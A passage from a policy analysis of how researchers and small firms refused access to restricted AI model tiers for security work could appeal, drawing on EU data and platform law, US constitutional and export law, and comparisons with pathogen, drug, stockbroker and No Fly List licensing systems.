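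European competition law is somewhat more open to such claims. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company may have to let others' apps work with a platform it has opened to outside developers. The company can still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security. A vendor might use this reasoning against an AI developer, but it would have to prove that the developer is dominant, and the developer would have an obvious security argument.

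### When software makes the decision

Suppose now that the researcher lives in Poland and that OpenAI's identity check rejected her without human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. In cases of contract or consent, the person can give her side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene, which is the closest thing to an appeal in any law that might cover the researcher.

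OpenAI could answer that people take part in its decisions. It says it reviews requests before enabling access, though it does not explain what a person does when an identity check fails. That answer might not be enough if staff simply follow the result from Persona, OpenAI's outside identity checker. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. A court could apply the same reasoning to Persona's checks.

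She would also have to show that the refusal affected her significantly, which is probably harder. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of online credit as an example of a significant effect. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber had significantly affected drivers by deactivating their accounts, because they lost income. The researcher, however, can still use ordinary ChatGPT and hunt for bugs. Records showing that blocked requests had cost her bounties would strengthen her case, but no court has decided whether losing access to a less restricted model is serious enough.

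Article 22 does not help someone who never applies for Daybreak Red because the tier excludes all individuals and has no form for them. OpenAI has not processed her data to make a decision about her, so she has no decision to contest. The right also belongs only to people, so a two-person firm could not use it to challenge a decision about the firm, although its owner might be able to challenge a failed check of her own passport.

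Her best first step would be a request under Article 15, which is free and which the company must normally answer within a month. She can ask for a copy of her data and, if the decision was automated, for meaningful information about how the system reached it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court weighs the claim.

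This is in tension with OpenAI's rule that support staff cannot give details of the checks. OpenAI is reasonably concerned that a full explanation would teach attackers how to pass them, but it could probably tell her that the system misread her date of birth without helping attackers. She could then have the error corrected under Article 16, even if a human had made the final decision.

If OpenAI refused, she could complain to the Polish data protection authority, which would probably work with its Irish counterpart because OpenAI serves the EU through an Irish company. A regulator could order the company to explain its decision or have a person reconsider her case. It would be much less likely to order OpenAI to admit her, because Article 22 lets her contest the decision but doesn't entitle her to use the model.

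### Whether the EU's platform rules apply

EU Regulation 2019/1150 also requires online platforms to give business users reasons for restricting or removing them, and requires all but small platforms to run an internal complaint system. But it protects only businesses that offer goods or services to consumers through a platform, such as sellers in an online marketplace. The researcher uses a model to look for flaws and sells nothing to consumers through it, so the regulation almost certainly does not help her.

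The Digital Services Act gives stronger rights to a different group, people who use hosting services and online platforms. Article 17 requires services that store users' content to give reasons when they restrict someone because that content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. Under Article 20, users of online platforms have at least six months to complain, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Article 21 lets them take the dispute to an independent body, as the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains. That body's decision is not binding, but it would give the user an outside opinion.

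The EU's Digital Services Act does not fit a refused application well. The company has not penalised the researcher for content she supplied, and her conversation with a model is private, whereas the act defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' information to the public. The companies also read the act narrowly. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes only some aspects of Claude.ai as within the act's scope. OpenAI's report for 2024 lists actions such as disabling a shared conversation, blocking a search result, or removing a post from its developer forum. The researcher would therefore have a stronger claim to an explanation if OpenAI removed her post from that forum than if it refused her application.

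ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine does not settle whether Articles 20 and 21 apply to it either, because those articles cover online platforms and a search engine is not automatically one. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, called ChatGPT a hybrid service and were unsure whether the chat function would ever be designated separately. The duties that come with the designation start in January 2027 and mainly concern risks to society, audits and data for researchers.

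Someone banned for what they typed would have a better argument. The recruiter who pasted in résumés, for example, could claim that OpenAI stores users' chats and so must give reasons under Article 17 when it closes an account over what those chats contain. Whether a chatbot counts as a storage service in this sense is untested.

### When a private refusal becomes a government act

The US Constitution restrains governments, so the researcher cannot claim that Anthropic denied her due process unless the refusal was in effect the government's. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a government is normally responsible for a private decision only if it coerced the decision or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was really the government's. A government that merely approves of a private decision is not responsible for it.

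*Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974) shows how demanding this is. A Pennsylvania woman sued an electric company for cutting off her power without what she considered adequate notice or a hearing. The company was state-certified, heavily regulated and at least a partial monopoly, but the Supreme Court held that it had acted privately because the state had not ordered the disconnection. Anthropic's rejection of an application for Defense Access looks even less like government action.

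The government has a larger role in Specialized Access, where it reviews applications with Anthropic. If officials vetoed an applicant whom Anthropic wanted to admit, a court might well treat the refusal as the government's. But this tier is closed to individuals, and an organisation would also have to show that it had an interest protected by due process, such as property. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a teacher whose one-year contract had expired was not owed a hearing, because hoping to be rehired did not give him a claim of entitlement. A new applicant for access to a model is in much the same position. An organisation that officials forced out after approval would have a better claim, because it would be losing access it already had.

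### Informal pressure

Officials can also pressure a company without ordering anything, and courts can review some of that pressure. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable for young people. It had no power to ban a book, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done. The Supreme Court held this unconstitutional. The plaintiffs were publishers who had not received the lists themselves, so the case helps people like the researcher, who are harmed by pressure on someone else.

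The court applied the same principle unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The court let the claim proceed because officials may not coerce a private company into punishing someone's speech for them. The case then returned to an appeals court, which held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted, so even a good claim may not lead to compensation.

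The White House's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 is the closest known parallel in AI. An excluded company could argue that OpenAI complied because it feared a directive like Anthropic's. But *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* were about officials suppressing speech. A researcher who wants a model to write exploits could argue that code is speech and that she has a right to receive it. Officials would reply that they were restricting a dangerous capability, regardless of anyone's opinions. No court has ruled on these arguments in a case about access to an AI model.

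The researcher would also have to connect the government pressure to her own refusal. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users claimed that federal officials had pushed platforms to restrict their posts. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the users had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were likely to harm them in future. This link is very hard to prove when a company gives no reasons for a refusal. The researcher could request records from the Commerce Department under the Freedom of Information Act, but the department can withhold classified material.

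### Challenging an export control

When the government acts through export law, its involvement is obvious, but courts have less power to review its decisions. Someone harmed by a federal agency's decision can usually ask a judge to overturn it as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Export Control Reform Act, on which Commerce Secretary Lutnick partly relied in June, exempts decisions made under it from that review and from the usual requirement to consult the public before making rules.

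Despite such an exemption, an applicant can generally still bring constitutional claims, or claim that an official plainly exceeded the powers in the statute. The doubts about whether remote access to a model counts as an export could support a claim of the second kind. But judges rarely accept such claims, which the Supreme Court compared in 2025 to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football.

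The export regulations provide an internal appeal. A person whom an administrative action affects "directly and adversely" normally has 45 days to ask the Commerce Department's under secretary for industry and security to reconsider it. A foreign researcher who lost Mythos 5 in June could have tried this, but it is unclear whether she would have qualified, because Lutnick's letter was addressed to Anthropic. She would also have been asking the under secretary to reverse Lutnick, his boss. Lutnick lifted the restriction after 18 days, well before the filing deadline.

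### Rights under the June order

President Trump's executive order creates no enforceable right against the government "or any other person", so the researcher could not use it to sue the government or Anthropic. If officials began to require permission in practice, she could embarrass them by citing the clause in which Trump disclaimed mandatory licensing, but she could not ask a court to enforce it.

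The order does not take away rights under other laws. If agencies chose trusted partners under its voluntary framework instead of export law, the exemption in the Export Control Reform Act would not apply, and an excluded organisation might seek ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act. It would have to show that an agency had made a final decision with legal consequences. The government could answer that it had only advised a developer, which remained free to choose its customers.

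## What other licensing systems show about fair appeals

Anthropic and OpenAI can refuse a solo researcher access without anyone outside the company reviewing the decision. In other fields, a biologist who wants to handle anthrax, a scientist who wants to study heroin and a stockbroker accused of fraud can each appeal a decision to someone other than the staff who made it, although the appeal may take years. Two systems that don't license anyone are also relevant, because appeals over AI access could involve secret evidence, as challenges to the US No Fly List have, and huge numbers of complaints, like those sent to Meta's Oversight Board.

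### Five systems compared

The Select Agent Program controls dangerous pathogens and toxins in the United States. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers scientists who work with controlled drugs and applies its strictest rules to Schedule I drugs such as heroin and LSD. FINRA is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram.

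| | Select Agent Program | DEA registration | FINRA discipline | No Fly List | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | Health or agriculture department, after a federal security check | DEA, after the health department assesses Schedule I research | A FINRA hearing panel | The FBI's screening centre | Meta |
| Criteria | Listed grounds for barring people; laboratory safety and security | Competence, merit of the research, public interest | Securities law and FINRA's rules | Assessed threat of terrorism | Meta's published content rules |
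| Reasons given | Notice of refusal; the grounds are public | A statement of the basis for refusal | A written decision naming the act, the rule and the penalty | Status and, where possible, an unclassified summary | The rule broken; a full decision if the Board takes the case |
| Who hears the appeal | The department's head, then a court | An administrative judge advises, DEA's head decides, then a court | A FINRA appeal council, the SEC, then a court | The head of the Transportation Security Administration, then a court | The Board, if it selects the case |
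| Time | 180 days for an individual to appeal; no deadline for the answer | No fixed limit for a contested case | 25 days to appeal, then 30 to go to the SEC; cases can last years | Over four years from lawsuit to first answers in *Latif* | Normally 90 days once selected |
| How an individual or student enters | Through a registered laboratory, with a personal check | A researcher registers; a student can work under a supervisor's registration | A firm must sponsor a broker; the first exam is open to anyone aged 18 | Nobody applies to fly; a refused traveller can file a complaint | Any user can appeal |

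### Pathogens and the Select Agent Program

The pathogen rules began after a private supplier's vetting failed. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection. The supplier told him he needed an established laboratory, so he faxed false information on forged letterhead and got an account (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security*). Staff became suspicious only when he phoned to complain about the delivery and described his experiments. Police found the vials unopened in his car. No law had barred him from buying the bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

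Congress responded in 1996 with a law that restricted transfers of listed pathogens but also required officials to keep them available for legitimate research and education. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, Congress extended the controls to anyone who possessed the pathogens. The eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* now requires each person who handles one to get approval from the health or agriculture department after a security risk assessment by the Attorney General.

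Some grounds for refusal are easy to check, such as a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use or a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces. Officials may also refuse someone whom an intelligence or law-enforcement agency reasonably suspects of certain terrorist links or of acting for a foreign power. An honest applicant cannot check for such a suspicion in advance and may have trouble answering it afterwards.

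A rejected individual has 180 days to appeal in writing to the health secretary, while a laboratory has 30 days to appeal a decision about its registration. According to the text in CustomsMobile's *Administrative review*, the appeal must include its factual basis, which is hard to provide without knowing the reason for the refusal. The rule sets no deadline for the secretary's answer, and a laboratory refused registration stays unregistered while it waits.

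The programme is open to small organisations despite its security rules. The eCFR defines an eligible entity to include a sole proprietorship, so a scientist who works alone can apply but needs a suitable laboratory. The rules also vary with how dangerous the pathogen is. In 2010 President Obama ordered stricter security for the most dangerous pathogens, partly in response to complaints that uniform rules hampered research on the others.

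In *Catching bugs*, a report for IAPS, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) judged that the programme had probably reduced risk. By 2016, when about 300 organisations were registered, officials had suspended or revoked about ten organisations' registrations. That suggests the inspections found real problems, but it doesn't show how many accidents or thefts they prevented. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, which could reflect good security, a lack of interest from thieves or thefts that nobody noticed. Anyone with enough training can also isolate some of the pathogens from nature, much as an attacker can use an open-weight model instead.

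### What the pathogen rules cost research

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known attempt to measure the burden. It compared published research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws took effect, excluding papers the rules would not have affected, such as reviews. The control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover. The study counted papers, authors and collaborations, and divided the number of papers by US research funding.

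| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in funding per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Research on *Klebsiella*, the control, also became more expensive, so the rules cannot explain the whole change. If anthrax and Ebola research would otherwise have followed the same trend, their costs rose by an additional factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and about 1.5 for Ebola.

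Even those figures probably reflect more than the effects of the rules. Funding for biodefence rose sharply at the same time, and a field that receives much more money may produce fewer papers per dollar under any rules. Morse adds that the study did not account for the type of research, the price of animal experiments in high-security laboratories or the growing share of salaries that universities charged to grants. These objections are sound, although Morse had some interest in defending the controls. He worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps run the programme, and had co-chaired the committee that designed the first controls.

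The other results were less discouraging. Annual publications increased, more institutions took part, and research did not concentrate around a few gatekeepers. New scientists entered the field, though many soon left. Morse suggests that some of those who left were graduate students who had finished their degrees. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but shrank in some anthrax research.

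Surveys also suggest that scientists accepted regulation in principle more readily than the burden of complying with it. In 2004 and 2005, about 40% of surveyed researchers reported spending research money on required security upgrades. In a later survey, 93.4% of respondents agreed that the pathogens should be regulated. But surveys of people still in the field leave out those who gave up the work, as more than one prominent scientist had publicly done.

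These costs don't transfer directly to AI, because a testing firm needs hardware keys and managed laptops, which are far cheaper than a high-security laboratory. The study's design is more useful, because someone could use it to compare how many flaws researchers find per paid hour before and after a new access rule, with a group the rule doesn't affect as a control.

### Drug research and the power to reverse

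Before DEA refuses a registration, it must send the applicant an order stating its reasons and offering a hearing. An administrative law judge, who works for the agency but did not investigate the case, hears the evidence and recommends a decision, which the head of DEA can reject.

The DEA can reject a judge's recommendation to approve an application, as it did with Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts. In 2001 he applied to grow marijuana for other researchers. The judge recommended approval in 2007, but the DEA rejected the recommendation in 2009, and a federal appeals court upheld the rejection in 2013. Craker was applying for a manufacturer's registration, which raised wider policy questions than an ordinary research application would.

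Congress has since dealt with part of the delay. For federally funded research and some clinical studies, a 2025 law gives DEA 45 days after receiving a complete request to register a new Schedule I researcher or begin formal proceedings against them. An AI gatekeeper could likewise have to approve an applicant or explain its objection by a fixed date.

The DEA can suspend a registration immediately if it finds an imminent danger to public health or safety. This resembles a developer's power to close an account during an attack, except that the registered person gets a hearing afterwards.

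### Stockbrokers and a private gatekeeper

FINRA is the closest model for a private AI gatekeeper because it can end a broker's career without being a government agency. Federal law requires it to state specific charges, let the accused respond and explain any penalty in writing. The law also requires FINRA to give anyone it refuses to admit the specific grounds and a chance to answer them.

A broker can appeal a FINRA penalty to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, where at least half the members come from outside the industry. The SEC can then cancel or reduce the penalty, and a federal court can review the SEC's decision. An appeal within FINRA generally puts the penalty on hold, but a bar from the industry normally takes effect during the SEC's review.

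A federal appeals court has questioned whether that last rule is constitutional. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), it held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC could review the expulsion. The court was concerned about a private body using government power without supervision. Anthropic does not use government power when it chooses its customers, but an independent vetting body might if a law required every developer to follow its decisions.

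### Facebook posts and too many appeals

Meta's Oversight Board shows that a company can bind itself voluntarily. Meta pays for the Board through a separate trust and has promised to carry out its decisions about particular posts unless doing so would break the law. The Board's broader policy recommendations are not binding.

Meta's Oversight Board decides very few of the appeals it receives. By the end of 2021, it had received more than a million appeals and decided 20 cases, overturning Meta in 14 of them. Those cases were unusually difficult or important, so the result doesn't mean that Meta was wrong 70% of the time. A board that took only exemplary cases could improve an AI company's rules, but a testing firm that had lost its income would need a decision on its own case.

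### The balancing test of *Mathews v. Eldridge*

Giving every refused applicant a full trial would be far too expensive, but a form letter that costs almost nothing corrects few mistakes. To decide how much procedure the government owes someone, American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reproduces.

George Eldridge received disability benefits for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency wrote to him that he seemed to have recovered, gave its reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. He replied that it already had enough. After the agency ended his benefits, he sued, arguing that he should have had a hearing first. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to two, after weighing three things:

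1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure would produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

On the first, the Court accepted that losing the benefits could cause serious hardship, especially since a final decision after a hearing took more than a year. But disability benefits did not depend on poverty, and Eldridge could receive retroactive payments if he won. On the second, the Court thought doctors' reports were reliable enough for officials to decide from written records, and Eldridge could see his file and respond to it. On the third, it reasoned that hearings would cost money, and so would paying people who turned out to be ineligible.

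The test doesn't bind a private company such as Anthropic, but any gatekeeper could use it to decide what process a refused applicant should get. For example, Anthropic might refuse a two-person testing firm access for exploit development.

The firm can still use Defense Access, open-weight models and its own skill, so it loses less than someone who loses the money they live on. But it may lose contracts, and nobody will compensate it for them if it wins its appeal. Delay is also unusually harmful. If the restricted model is four months ahead of the best downloadable model, a year-long appeal like those available to Eldridge would end long after that lead had disappeared.

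The benefit of extra procedure depends on the reason for the refusal. If Anthropic has misread a certificate or missed a public credit for finding a flaw, a second person can correct the mistake from the documents. If it doubts that a client reference is genuine, it could learn more from a video call with the firm and its client than from another form. For the public, the downsides of extra procedure include the reviewer's time and, more importantly, the chance of letting in an attacker.

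An invented example shows how these costs compare. Suppose 100 firms appeal, of which 90 are honest and ten are fronts for attackers. Each review costs $1,000. Half the honest firms gain access, and each front has a 1 in 20 chance of being admitted by mistake. If access is worth $20,000 to an honest firm, the 45 that get it gain $900,000, which leaves $800,000 after the $100,000 spent on reviews. The reviews also admit half an attacker on average, so they are worthwhile unless each admitted attacker would do more than $1.6 million of additional damage.

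An attack on a hospital could easily cause more damage than that. If a more careful review costs $3,000 but admits only one attacker in 100, the break-even damage rises to $6 million, even though the reviews cost three times as much. The gatekeeper should therefore spend more on each appeal for exploit development. The cheaper review may be enough for basic defensive work, where an attacker gains less.

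### The parts of a workable appeal

An appeal needs published criteria, because a reviewer cannot judge a refusal without knowing what the applicant had to prove. But a closed list of criteria would be too rigid. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found that the pathogen programme's checklists handled known dangers well but new ones poorly. The gatekeeper could keep a general power to refuse applications for serious risk, as long as it had to explain how the risk arose in the applicant's case.

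The applicant then needs written reasons specific enough to answer. The two-person firm can't tell from "You do not meet our requirements" what it needs to fix. If Anthropic wrote that it could not confirm the firm's second client reference, the firm could supply another or ask the client to call.

The deadline should reflect how quickly the model loses its lead. Suppose the initial decision takes two weeks, the firm needs ten days to prepare its appeal, and the reviewer has another two weeks to decide. A firm that wins its appeal would then have lost 38 days of a four-month lead, with about two thirds left. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the case should go to a more senior reviewer.

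The person who hears an appeal should not be the one who made the first decision, report to that person, or compete with the applicant. Another employee on the same team could catch clerical errors but might hesitate to contradict a manager. If the applicant is a vendor whose scanner competes with Anthropic's, only a reviewer from outside Anthropic would be convincing.

While the appeal is pending, a new applicant could work at a lower tier, as Anthropic already allows during Red Team reviews. Officials similarly issued provisional registrations and grants of access under the pathogen rules in 2003 to applicants whose security checks were unfinished, according to the Federal Register. An existing user should normally keep their tier until the appeal ends, unless the gatekeeper has evidence of serious misuse. Neither new applicants nor existing users should get interim access if the evidence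 suggests they are attackers.

The reviewer also needs the power to reverse the refusal, or the firm could end up like Craker. The developer could still suspend the firm later because of new evidence, but it should not be able to restore the refusal simply because it disagrees with the reviewer.

Finally, the gatekeeper should publish the results of appeals. A single percentage can mislead, as the Eldridge case shows. The parties put the reversal rate anywhere from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those that claimants appealed at a late stage. The Court distrusted both figures, partly because claimants could add new evidence. Similarly, Anthropic reversed about 11% of the account bans that users appealed, but only about 0.4% of all bans. A useful report would give both rates and separate original mistakes from cases that the applicant won with new evidence.

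The Supreme Court has required a fuller hearing than this before officials cut off welfare payments, including a chance to confront hostile witnesses. Most access appeals would depend on documents, and a short call could settle many of the rest.

### When the reasons are secret

Written reasons are harder to give when they would expose an informant or teach attackers how to pass vetting. Officials who run the No Fly List used to handle this by disclosing almost nothing. Travellers denied boarding could complain to the Department of Homeland Security, but officials would not tell them whether they were on the list or why.

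Thirteen US citizens and permanent residents sued over the No Fly List, and in *Latif v. Holder* (2014) the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon held that the procedure for challenging a listing violated their right to due process. *The Bigger No Fly List Problem* (Schlanger, 2014) explains that Judge Anna Brown treated a listing as a stigmatising restriction on the freedom to travel abroad. She ordered the government to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list and give them reasons they could respond to. It could do this with an unclassified summary or by showing classified evidence to a lawyer with security clearance. Officials could withhold more in a particular case if disclosure would create an undue risk.

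The government told seven of the plaintiffs that they were not on the list and revised its procedure for the other six. In *Defendants' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment*, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that the revised procedure fully met constitutional requirements, while the plaintiffs' lawyers at the ACLU argued that it still did not. In her *Opinion and Order* (2016), Brown found that the revised procedure satisfied most of her requirements in principle. An appeals court upheld it in 2019 for the plaintiffs still in the case.

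A summary can be too vague to answer. "We have concerns about your associations" could refer to a business partner, a cousin or someone with a similar name. The applicant has to guess, and may reveal private information unrelated to the case.

Independent review is most valuable when applicants learn the least about why they were refused. In 2005 police stopped Rahinah Ibrahim, a doctoral student at Stanford, from boarding a flight because her name was on the No Fly List. She sued the following year, but it emerged only at a trial in late 2013 that an FBI agent had misunderstood a form and ticked the wrong boxes. She could not have found the mistake from a summary of the agent's conclusion, but a reviewer with access to the form might have spotted it quickly.

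A gatekeeper for AI access could write refusal notices that state its concern without revealing how it discovered the problem. If it has detected a forged client reference, it could write that it was unable to verify the firm's past work, without saying which detail exposed the forgery. If an intelligence agency believes that a foreign government secretly controls the firm, the gatekeeper could cite a concern about ownership and invite the firm to submit its ownership records. A reviewer with clearance would see the evidence withheld from the firm. Attackers would learn a little from these notices, but they already learn something from being refused.

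Sometimes even naming the subject of the evidence would reveal too much. The reviewer should then have to agree that disclosure was impossible, and examine the evidence more sceptically because nobody has been able to answer it. In some British national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate also sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded person, though the two generally cannot discuss the evidence afterwards. Special advocates would be too expensive for routine refusals but reasonable when officials want to exclude an established firm from every leading model.

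### What each gatekeeper could supply

| Part of the appeal | Developer | Public authority | Independent vetting body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Already in place to some extent | Congress or an agency could set them | Could agree them with developers |
| Written reasons and deadlines | Could promise them now | A statute could require them and a court could enforce them | Could write them into its rules |
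| Independent reviewer | Would have to appoint an outsider | An administrative judge, then a court | A separate panel without competing firms |
| Interim access | Easy, because it controls the tiers | Would have to order developers to provide it | Would need developers' agreement |
| Power to reverse | Would have to bind itself, as Meta has | Could come from statute | Would need a contract or a law |
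| Published statistics | Could publish its own | Could publish figures for all developers | Could publish figures for participating developers |
| Secret evidence | Sees what officials choose to share | Can show it to a cleared reviewer | Would need cleared staff and official cooperation |

Developers could supply most of this without waiting for Congress. The difficult part is the outside reviewer, who might order a developer to serve a firm it still distrusts. Meta accepted a similar loss of control, but wrongly restoring a post usually does less damage than wrongly approving an attacker. A developer might reasonably start by accepting binding review of paperwork mistakes, but only nonbinding recommendations in cases where it suspects the applicant of malice.

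A public authority could give applicants the strongest rights, but Craker's case shows that applicants with formal rights can still face long delays and an agency that has the last word. An independent body could hear appeals sooner if developers agreed in advance to follow its decisions. Under open access, nobody would need to appeal a rejected application, but customers would still need a hearing if a company closed their accounts for suspected misuse.

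### Sponsorship for people without compliance staff

An appeal doesn't help someone whom the rules exclude correctly. A student may not have published any security flaws, and a solo researcher may be unable to supply background checks, managed devices and a security officer. Other systems let an institution or supervisor meet some requirements on a person's behalf. A DEA-registered scientist can supervise a student who has no registration. In the pathogen programme, a laboratory appoints a responsible official, maintains security and applies for access for its staff, while the government checks each person separately. At the end of 2012, just over 400 registered facilities covered more than 13,000 approved people, or roughly 30 each.

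A university could do the same for exploit development. It would register once, name a responsible official and provide locked-down machines. A professor would vouch for a student's project, the developer or vetting body would check the student's identity, and the student would lose access when they left the course.

Universities may be slow to cooperate, however. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that offer academics AI tools or computing power, none for offensive security. Nine stated who was eligible, and five accepted only certain types of institution. But in at least eight, the public terms did not make clear that award winners could do the intended research without further action by their institution. Lavinda used AI to code the documents twice, and the two passes agreed poorly on this point, so the exact number is uncertain.

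Lavinda also described her own case at an American university. A developer had awarded her a workspace with 25 seats, and university policy required her to contact the IT department before using even a free AI product. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public or unrestricted data. The system created a ticket, but she received no substantive reply in 18 days, and the university still had not answered when she published. This is one participant's account, so it doesn't show how common such delays are. But exploit development would worry a university much more than a chemistry project with public data.

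A sponsoring university would therefore need to set its own deadline, name the person who makes the decision, and give students a way to challenge a refusal within the university. Otherwise sponsorship would add another gatekeeper. Developers could pay each participating university a fixed sum to cover the extra work.

People outside universities would need other sponsors. An open-source foundation could vouch for a maintainer, and a bug bounty platform could vouch for a bug hunter whose reports it had already checked. Tiny testing firms could share a security officer and a set of managed devices, with a shared credential for each tester. Anthropic would have to change its rules first, because Red Team Access currently covers only people on an organisation's own named team.

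Researchers should also be able to get access without a sponsor, since some may have quarrelled with a platform or work on flaws that no foundation cares about. Stockbroking partly allows this. A firm must sponsor a broker's full registration, but anyone aged 18 or over can take the introductory exam without a sponsor. A gatekeeper could similarly let unsponsored researchers prove their skill in a supervised practical test, then give those who pass exploit-development access only inside a monitored environment that it runs.
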